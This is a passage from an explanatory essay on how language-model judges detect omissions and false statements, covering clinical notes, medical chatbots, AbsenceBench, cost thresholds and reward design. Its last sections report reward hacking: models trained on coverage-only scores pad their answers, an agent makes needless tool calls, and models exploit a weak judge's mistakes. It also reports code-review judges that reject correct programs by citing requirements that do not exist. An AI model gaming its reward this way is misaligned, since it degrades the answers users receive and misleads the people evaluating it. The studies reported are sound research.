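Fox and colleagues saw an especially clear movement along the curve on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled wrong statements. MEDEC contains no omissions, but asking the judge to check for completeness still raised detection of the wrong statements from 87.8% to 96.8%, and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. With pass marks that held false alarms at 10%, the judge detected the same share of errors with and without the request, so the request had only made it flag more of everything.

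Other remedies did little better. One was an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. It raised one checker's paired score by 5.2 points on the consultations used to select prompts, but the winning prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the original on new consultations.

Explicitly telling the judge to report omissions did help slightly. Composo, the company where Fox works, uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that exclusion lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions. Developers who want omissions flagged would evidently do better to ask the judge for them, though the paired score with the new instruction was still only 0.556.

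The result also varies by model. With the one-call scoring prompt that asks about completeness, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 19.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the same prompt, the GPT-family judge detected 4.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. Gemini's paired score was still much higher for commissions (0.961) than for omissions (0.683). Users can't turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the small amount of reasoning.

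### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question with many narrow ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
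3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and returns a separate verdict on it.
4. A rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline detected 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It did better on omissions that the researchers' rubric graded as critical, catching 60 of 151 (39.7%).

A single prompt produced by the optimiser can do something similar by telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each. This prompt helped little with reasoning turned off. With a reasoning budget, the judge gave almost every clean note a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues could treat any lower score as a flag. Using the majority verdict of three runs, they detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

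The single prompt costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline ($0.046 per note against $0.45), but it returns only a number. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can go straight to the clindamycin allergy instead of rereading the whole note. The gap between their false-alarm rates is uncertain because it is based on 3 and 7 wrongly flagged notes. Fox and colleagues also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, although they then applied the rules unchanged to more notes.

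Splitting the check into individual facts isn't enough if the list of facts is bad. Fox and colleagues built a deliberately naive method, modelled on Ragas, for comparison. It listed about 62 facts per consultation, with no step to remove unimportant ones, and flagged any note that didn't fully cover every fact. It flagged 99.0% of the notes with omissions and 98.7% of those without.

If a good note has a 7% chance of leaving out any given fact, and the omissions are independent, the chance that it includes all 62 facts is 0.93⁶², or about 1%. If any missing fact triggered a flag, about 99% of such notes would be flagged. The pipeline avoids this by flagging a note only when a critical fact is missing. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0% and false alarms to 35.7%.

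Averaging the verdicts causes the opposite problem, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a subset of 47 consultations, flagging notes with low average coverage detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

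Fox and colleagues used that subset to work out which part of the method helps. The table gives paired scores for omissions.

| Set-up | Paired score |
|---|---|
| one overall score, no list, no reasoning | 0.570 |
| the same, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| the same, with reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| the same, with both the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| a separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

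Giving the judge a list closes about 30% of the gap between the first row and the last, and giving it a reasoning budget closes about 46%. Neither works as well as making it give a verdict on each fact. Even with the list, the judge used only four overall scores for 198 notes, too few to reflect one missing fact. The two rows with a list and an overall score come from single runs, so their exact values are unreliable.

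The pipeline's success with omissions comes with a weakness on commissions, where its coverage score reached a paired score of only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt. Like any check for required content, the pipeline needs a second check for unsupported additions.

### Whether the test favours the remedy

The pipeline lists the facts in a transcript and looks for them in the note. Fox and colleagues built the test in almost the same way, by listing the facts and removing one from the note. The pipeline might therefore do well because of this similarity rather than an ability to find omissions that matter.

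The naive recipe used different prompts and had the judge model itself extract the facts, yet on the same notes its coverage score reached a paired score of 0.801, level with the best run of a simpler version of the pipeline. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one set of prompts or one model for listing facts. But the naive recipe also lists the transcript's facts, so its result leaves open whether the test defines an omission in a way that suits methods that do this.

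The second reply is that the lists used in the test are probably not just a model's peculiar idea of what a consultation contains. The extraction method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that authors had written down for scripted consultations.

Fox, the lead author and a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Fox had designed both the test and the pipeline at a company that sells evaluation tools. In six of the ten notes, the pipeline had identified the fact that the researchers had removed, so the review mostly confirmed that the removals were real. An independent clinician has since applied the severity rubric to findings from another study by the same group, but nobody outside the group has reviewed the judges' verdicts on these notes.

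Real notes give a better test. Fox and colleagues ran three of the judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The same group had previously verified an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

| Judge | Test notes: detection | Test notes: false alarms | Real notes: detection | Real notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
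| pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the real notes, the detection rates of the pipeline and the single prompt more than doubled, but their false-alarm rates rose about eightfold and sevenfold, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier work missed, since its panel of models was strict about what it accepted. When Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's pass mark using the real notes, it detected 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight designs detected 29.9% at a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, so the single prompt was still better, but by much less than on the test notes.

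The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it named that omission, judging by the overlap in wording. So checking facts one at a time finds real omissions, but it is less certain how much better this works than a direct question in everyday use. Any team that adopts this method will have to set the pass mark using its own outputs.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the text

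Both methods fail when the note restates the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), about the rate at which it flags clean notes.

In a typical case, the examination section no longer records a finding, but the doctor's conclusions still mention it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the remaining mention was under a different heading from the deleted one. Fox and colleagues call this an open problem, because a reader who looks in the usual place won't find the fact.

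However, a judge that passes these notes is correct by the definition of entailment, because a note that states a fact anywhere entails that the fact is true. The notes fail a stricter requirement about where the fact belongs, which nobody had given the judge. That requirement needs a different hypothesis, such as "The note records the patient's allergy under Allergies" instead of "The note records the patient's allergy". Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, which is equivalent to using the stricter hypothesis.

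### Judging completeness without a source

A judge checking an AI scribe's note can take its list of facts from the transcript, but a judge checking a chatbot's answer to a patient's question has to work out for itself what a complete answer would contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model, OpenBioLLM 70B, on this harder task.

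One of their two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked the omissions in each answer and rated how much harm they could cause. The researchers counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission rated worse than mild, and 34% of the answers met that definition.

Every combination of model and prompt had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert, so the judges' scores barely distinguished the answers that clinicians found incomplete from the rest. Clinicians using these scores would have to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which is no better than picking answers at random.

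Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information mostly raised the judges' detection and false-alarm rates together. With the simplest rating scale, GPT-5 Mini's detection rate on MedExpert rose from 52% to 82%, and its AUC went from 0.55 to 0.56. Its false-alarm rate, inferred from the paper's other figures, rose from about 42% to about 69%.

Results were slightly better on the second dataset, 1,281 conversations selected from HealthBench, where the AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Here the examples sometimes improved the AUC as well as changing the pass mark. Llama's AUC on the simplest scale, for instance, rose from 0.53 to 0.63. But the HealthBench labels are weaker evidence of what clinicians think, because GPT-4.1 produced them by grading answers against criteria that clinicians had written.

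DeLucia and colleagues also tried checklists, in which a judge wrote its own criteria for each MedExpert question and then marked each criterion as met or not met. This resembles the pipeline that worked for clinical notes, but the AUC was only 0.50 or 0.51. GPT-5 Mini flagged nearly every answer. In about 81% of the checklists' false alarms, the judge had flagged something the clinician considered optional.

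The difference probably lies in where the items come from. A transcript limits what can go on the list, and the severity grades limit it further, whereas a model can always add another thing that a medical answer might mention. With a HealthBench version of the checklist, which used the clinicians' criteria, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude that result as circular because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to create the labels. It still shows that different models mostly agree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. However, they can't reliably choose the criteria that clinicians would choose.

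A judge can correctly call an answer incomplete but misidentify what is missing. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping concerns in 45.2% and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited missing advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge cited a missing list of warning signs and conditions that make exercise unsafe. A program that rewrote the answer using the judge's feedback would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini made the comparisons.

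The kettle shop's case is more like the scribe's than the medical chatbot's, because the shop has already listed what a reply must include and its judge doesn't have to infer the requirements. If the shop asked the judge whether a reply was complete without giving it the list, it would be setting the task on which these models performed worst.

### Finding deleted lines

Unlike the medical experiments, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) requires no judgement about what matters. It gives a model a complete document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and asks it to list the missing lines. The documents are poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short program can solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

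Language models in 2025 could not reliably notice what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, had the best average F1 at 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6. Gemini scored 95.4 on numbers, 87.3 on poems and 30.9 on code, while Claude scored 96.0 on numbers, 72.7 on poems and 40.0 on code.

These scores are out of date. In May 2026, *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reported a new run of the benchmark in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. The model still found code hard, and its score depended heavily on the set-up. It scored 23.4 on one automatically written version of the test and 44.7 on another. The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published results, and the 2025 models still led the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* in June 2026.

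Fu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inserting lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems and the code and asking three models to find them. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. When the same models had to find deleted lines, they scored 30.2 to 73.5 on poems and 29.0 to 35.7 on code.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between additions and omissions. A sentence about Hogwarts stands out in computer code even to someone who has never seen the original, while a reader can find a deleted line only by comparing the two versions. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test. The clinical notes are better because their added and altered facts were meant to be mistakes that a scribe could plausibly make. Judges still found these far more easily than omissions.

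### Explanations for the blind spot

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the usual design for a language model, draws on earlier parts of a text. At each position, the model forms a query, compares it with a key for every position available to it, and gives the most weight to the closest matches. A deleted line has no position in the copy, so there is no key for the query to match.

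To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Marking the gaps with a row of underscores also helped, but less.

The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where a line is missing, which would help any reader. Putting markers at random places, including places where no line was missing, would separate the two effects. Fox and colleagues point out that a judge couldn't use markers in practice, because whoever inserted them would already have to know what was missing.

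The original document is in the same prompt, so the missing line has a position and a key there. A model could search the copy for each line of the original in turn. On this view, models fail because they don't carry out this comparison step by step, not because attention prevents it.

Several results favour this second explanation. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 63.6 to 71.2. Models often wrote several times as many words as the document contained, which led Fu and colleagues to suspect that the models were reconstructing the document. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on poems and numbers would be hard to explain if attention itself kept models from detecting gaps, unless the model's design differs from earlier ones in some unpublished way. In the clinical notes, requiring a verdict on each fact helped more than anything else, even though it did not mark the gaps.

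Models may also fail to identify what they need to check. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tested AI agents with web search on requests for recommendations where a recent event had made an obvious choice unsuitable. For example, a trip planner might suggest a museum that has temporarily closed. The agents did up to 27.5 percentage points better when asked about the event directly, even at a high reasoning setting. In more than half of the failures, the agent had never searched to see whether the relevant fact had changed.

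Although these agents were looking for changes in the world rather than gaps in a text, the pattern matches what *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found: reviewers readily proposed additions to answer keys but seldom proposed the items that were missing. It also fits DeLucia and colleagues' finding that judges that passed an incomplete answer usually showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. However, not knowing what to check can't be the whole explanation for the clinical notes, because giving the judge the list of facts closed only about 30% of the gap.

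If judges miss omissions mostly because of the procedure they are given, developers can already do a good deal by supplying a list and requiring a verdict on each item. They would need new kinds of model if attention were the main obstacle. The evidence leans towards procedure, at least where the judge has a source to compare with. None of these studies examined attention inside a model, so attention could still account for part of the problem.

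### How human reviewers compare

People may not share this weakness, though one might expect them to, since an omission leaves no wrong sentence to notice. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the wrong statements.

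That suggests the large gap between commissions and omissions is specific to language models. The evidence is thin, though, because Fox and colleagues did not test people on their own notes, and reviewing a short message is a different task from comparing a long note with a transcript.

Other published detection rates vary with the difficulty of the task. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, by Shen and colleagues (2026), twelve radiologists each found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports, with a mean of 61.8%. Missing words are easier to spot because the sentence often makes no sense without them.

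The best automated methods had detection rates of 24.6% and 36.9%, in the same range as the physicians who reviewed messages. Both detected less than the clinicians who could consult the source, even though the automated methods had the transcript. But Fox and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for the human reviewers, so it isn't clear how many sound texts those reviewers would have flagged at their detection rates. A shop that sends doubtful replies to its staff can't assume that they will find whatever the judge missed. It should at least give them the list of requirements, so they don't have to remember what a reply should contain.

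## Weighing false alarms against missed violations

Every checker described so far lets some violations through and flags some good outputs. Choosing a checker, or setting its pass mark, means deciding how many of each error to accept. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a reply breaks a requirement, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation. Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the reply then costs (1 − p) × F on average, and passing it costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

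(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same threshold and points out that it can differ from case to case, so the shop can set one for each requirement. Suppose the assistant rewrites every flagged reply, and a needless rewrite costs £1 in delay. Leaving the safety line number out of a reply to an injured customer might cost £500 on average, while leaving out a courtesy line such as "Thank you for your message" might cost 10p.

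| Missing content | False alarm | Missed violation | Flag if the probability of a violation exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety line number | £1 | £500 | 1 ÷ 501 = 0.2% |
| courtesy line | £1 | £0.10 | 1 ÷ 1.10 = 91% |

If a reply has a 10% chance of lacking the safety number, passing it costs £50 on average and flagging it costs 90p. If it has the same chance of lacking the courtesy line, passing it costs 1p and flagging it still costs 90p. A checker that flags any violation it considers more than 50% likely uses the right threshold only if a missed violation costs as much as a false alarm.

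The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. Among replies that the checker gives a 10% chance of a violation, about 10% should have one. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Using that threshold instead of 50% cuts the expected loss by 17.4%, because it catches a group of patients whose true risk is 40%. An overconfident model puts that group's risk at 22.9%, which is below the threshold, so the improvement disappears. If a checker's probabilities are unreliable, developers have to recalibrate them or find the best threshold by trial, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) advises.

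Human review is a third option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a common version, in which the classifier makes no decision on cases close to its threshold. Suppose a review costs 25p and the reviewer is always right. For the safety number, review is the cheapest option whenever the probability of a violation is between 0.05% and 75%. For the courtesy line, review is never worthwhile, because passing a bad reply costs only 10p.

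### How false alarms add up over a list

An output that meets all its requirements still has to get past every check. If each of n checks wrongly flags a good output with probability e, and their errors are independent, the share of good outputs with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per check, the share grows quickly.

| Number of requirements | Good outputs flagged at least once |
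|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 62 | 71% |

To keep the total at 5% with 25 requirements, each check could err on only about 0.2% of good outputs.

One judge that Fox and colleagues tested wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation. It flagged 67.7% of the notes with an omission and 50.9% of the clean notes. If any failed check were enough to flag a note, 25 independent checks that each wrongly failed 2.8% of the time would produce the same false-alarm rate. The comparison is loose because this judge combined its answers into a score.

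Real checks are rarely independent. If all 25 checks wrongly flagged the same outputs, they would flag only 2% of good outputs, and if no two wrongly flagged the same output, they would flag 50%. Both cases produce 500 false alarms per 1,000 good outputs, so dependence changes only how many outputs the alarms affect.

Errors probably cluster on awkwardly worded outputs. Suppose each check errs on 20% of the outputs in an awkward tenth and never errs on the rest. The error rate per check is still 2%, but 25 checks flag about 10% of good outputs instead of 40%, and 62 checks flag hardly any more. The shop can measure its own rate of false alarms by counting how many of its approved replies receive at least one flag.

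Dependence is less welcome when the shop wants a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 MNLI pairs, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

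9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Wrong "contradiction" labels made up 51% of the errors on those pairs, so adding judges may do little to reduce false alarms in a contradiction check. The panel was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to validate labels for online shopping data, found that 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each individual judge. Errors were more correlated between set-ups from the same model family (0.53) than between those from different families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family contributes more than adding a new prompt.

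Suppose two judges each raise false alarms on 10% of good replies, and the shop flags a reply only if both object. If their false alarms were independent, the shop would wrongly flag 1% of good replies. With a correlation of 0.39 between the false alarms, it would wrongly flag about 4.5%.

### How common violations are

You can't tell how many flags are correct from detection and false-alarm rates alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain an omission, and the two best methods for clinical notes keep the rates they had on the test notes.

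| | Single prompt with reasoning | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Omissions flagged | 37 | 25 |
| Omissions missed | 63 | 75 |
| Good outputs flagged | 56 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 50% |

If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs contained an omission, the share of correct flags would fall to 6% for the single prompt and 8% for the pipeline. If 500 did, the shares would rise to 86% and 90%. The same checker therefore produces mostly false flags when the assistant seldom leaves anything out.

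The better method depends on the cost of a missed violation relative to a false alarm. With 100 omissions per 1,000 outputs, the single prompt finds about 12 more than the pipeline and raises about 32 more false alarms. The following ranges are based on the total cost of the errors and exclude the price of running the checks.

| Cost of a missed omission, as a multiple of a false alarm | Cheapest policy |
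|---|---|
| below 1.0 | flag nothing |
| 1.0 to 2.6 | pipeline |
| 2.6 to 13 | single prompt |
| above 13 | flag everything |

Neither method would be good enough for the safety number, where the ratio is 500. About 7% of the outputs that the single prompt passes contain an omission, far above the threshold of 0.2%. The text search for R4 is a better check. For the courtesy line, a flagged output has only a 40% chance of containing a violation, well below the 91% threshold, so the shop should ignore the flag.

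The share of outputs that a checker flags is also a poor estimate of the share that are faulty. The pipeline would flag 4.9% of these outputs, about half the true figure of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's raw score with its known error rates. In the terms used here, the correction is

share with a violation = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

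For the pipeline, this gives (4.9% − 2.7%) ÷ (24.6% − 2.7%), or 10%.

The correction magnifies errors when its denominator is small, a problem examined in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). An error of one percentage point in the share flagged shifts the pipeline's estimate by 4.6 points. For the simple yes/no judge, which detected 40.3% of omissions with 31.8% false alarms, the shift would be almost 12 points. The error rates must also be measured on outputs similar to those being checked, and both methods' error rates changed greatly on real clinical notes.

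### Judges that reject correct work

False alarms are unusually easy to identify in software, because running a program can show whether it works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses more than 700 programming tasks, each with a written specification, a correct program and a faulty one. Five language models judged whether each program met its specification, without running it. Under one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. Under the most detailed prompt, they also had to explain any rejection and fix the program.

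The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. A false alarm here is a correct program that the model rejected, which Jin and Chen call a false negative.

| Model | False alarms, yes/no | False alarms, full prompt | Faulty programs missed, yes/no | Faulty programs missed, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
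| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The full prompt made every model stricter. GPT-4o caught 4 more faulty programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, that change is worthwhile only if a missed fault is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If one program in ten were faulty, a missed fault would have to be more than 170 times as bad.

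Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the model alleged a mistake in the program's logic, often without a testable example. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the specification, a fault that also spoiled many model-written test suites. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Asking a judge to quote the requirement that an output breaks should expose some of the invented requirements.

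An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested a prompt that asks the model to describe what the program should do, describe what it does, and compare the two point by point. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 52.4% when asked directly and 11.0% when also asked to explain and fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve, staying at 78.0%. The study included only correct programs, so a prompt that made the judge accept everything would have scored 100%.

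The 2026 study tested a safer remedy. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on a set of tests and overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix changes nothing or makes things worse. The average false alarm rate on HumanEval across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. A few more faulty programs got through, and GPT-4o's rate of missed faults rose from 0% to 1.8%.

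A shop can't run a customer reply, but it could borrow the idea by having the judge insert whatever it believes is missing. If the inserted sentence only repeats something in the original reply, the flag was probably wrong. None of these studies tested this. The models they used are older than the best current ones, so the rates matter less than the effect of asking a judge to find and repair faults.

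### The four rules compared

Each requirement in the table is worded as a statement that is true of any compliant output, and the labels are assumed to be correct. The output is the premise in the first three rows.

| Rule | Violations it misses | Good outputs it flags | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag contradictions only | omissions of required content | none | lists of prohibitions; finding wrong values |
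| flag anything short of entailment | false or unwanted additions that no requirement covers | outputs that are rightly silent on a prohibition or on an obligation that doesn't apply | disclosures that every output must make |
| flag contradictions and send neutral results to review | whatever the reviewer overlooks | whatever the reviewer wrongly rejects | small numbers of outputs; requirements with vague wording |
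| require entailment both ways | none | the same as the second rule, plus any output with a detail that the requirements don't state | paraphrases; text that must express a fixed set of facts |

The kettle shop's list mixes obligations and prohibitions, so no single row suits it. The shop should use the verdict table, where a neutral result counts as a failure on R2 and a pass on R3.

If the classifier is imperfect, the shop can have a person read a sample of the neutral replies for each requirement and find what share of them break it. The shop can then use that share as the probability to compare with the cost threshold.

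### What each rule rewards

Developers often train a model on a checker's score, or generate several outputs and keep the one that scores best. Both methods favour outputs whose violations the scoring rule doesn't penalise.

A rule that penalizes only contradictions never penalizes a blank answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with such a rule in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted a set of retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. On short factual questions, the larger model learned to answer "I don't know" more often, and its share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. This was intended, since the prompt invited the model to admit uncertainty.

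Long answers, by contrast, kept nearly as many correct claims and lost many false ones. But the training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. These limits probably protected the content, because the reward itself did not favour keeping a sentence. If a shop trained its assistant this way, only such limits would preserve the required disclosures, though this is an inference, as the experiment did not involve a list of obligations.

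Scoring the share of claims that are true creates a similar incentive. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested one training method with about a ninth of the original training steps. The share of true claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on another set of questions, but the answers became less detailed. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model for accuracy and detail led it to add correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. Judges preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Rewarding accuracy and relevance raised that to 54.4%.

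A rule that rewards only the coverage of obligations encourages padding, because an extra sentence might satisfy another item and can't lose a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using lists of criteria in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of content. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the lists, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

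*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) tested a remedy on the same kind of task. Its reward combines coverage with precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward splits one unit of credit per criterion among the sentences that address it, so each sentence earns less when a point is repeated.

| Reward | Criteria covered | Precision | Length (untrained = 1) | Preferred to the untrained model |
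|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| coverage, with two added criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Adding two criteria to a long list hardly helped. The combined reward worked much better because it uses the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, which stays low if either one is low. With a simple average, coverage fell to 26.2% because the model made up for poor coverage with high precision. Language models judged the preferences, but the changes in length don't depend on those judgments. The combined reward also causes false alarms, since it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps meet a criterion. For example, the offer of a free return in the kettle reply would count against the reply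 unless the list mentioned returns.

Agents can also pad their work with unnecessary actions. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a model for making the software calls that a chemistry question needed, without penalizing extra ones. The model made 98.25% of the required calls, but it averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were enough, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this.

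How a checker combines its verdicts also matters, because a weighted sum lets several minor items make up for a missing critical one. For the shop, courtesy lines should not offset a missing safety number, however many there are. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a trained model's medical answer that first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters. Its remedy was to group related criteria and give credit only when the whole group holds, which raised a measure of appropriateness by 10.8 points without reducing coverage.

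Training also steers a model toward answers that the checker wrongly accepts. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly awarded credits early in training on medical tasks and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the judge had accepted an answer that met only one part of a joint criterion. Splitting joint criteria into separate ones would prevent this error.

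The same problem arises when training a checker. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for reproducing the criticisms that people had made, without penalising extra ones, and the model learned to write too many. A checker trained only on its detection rate would likewise learn to flag everything.

The incentives described here for the other rules are inferred from how those rules work. If a neutral result counts as a failure even for prohibitions, the assistant gains by adding denials, such as "This message does not promise compensation", to every reply. If neutral results go to review without penalty, vague promises become safer for the assistant than clear ones. Requiring the output and the requirements to entail each other rewards copying the requirements word for word.

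*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) uses both directions without creating that last incentive. It rewards a clinical note for entailing a list of reference claims, and separately for making only claims that the consultation transcript entails. The note can include any detail the patient or doctor mentioned, but leaving out a reference claim still lowers its score.
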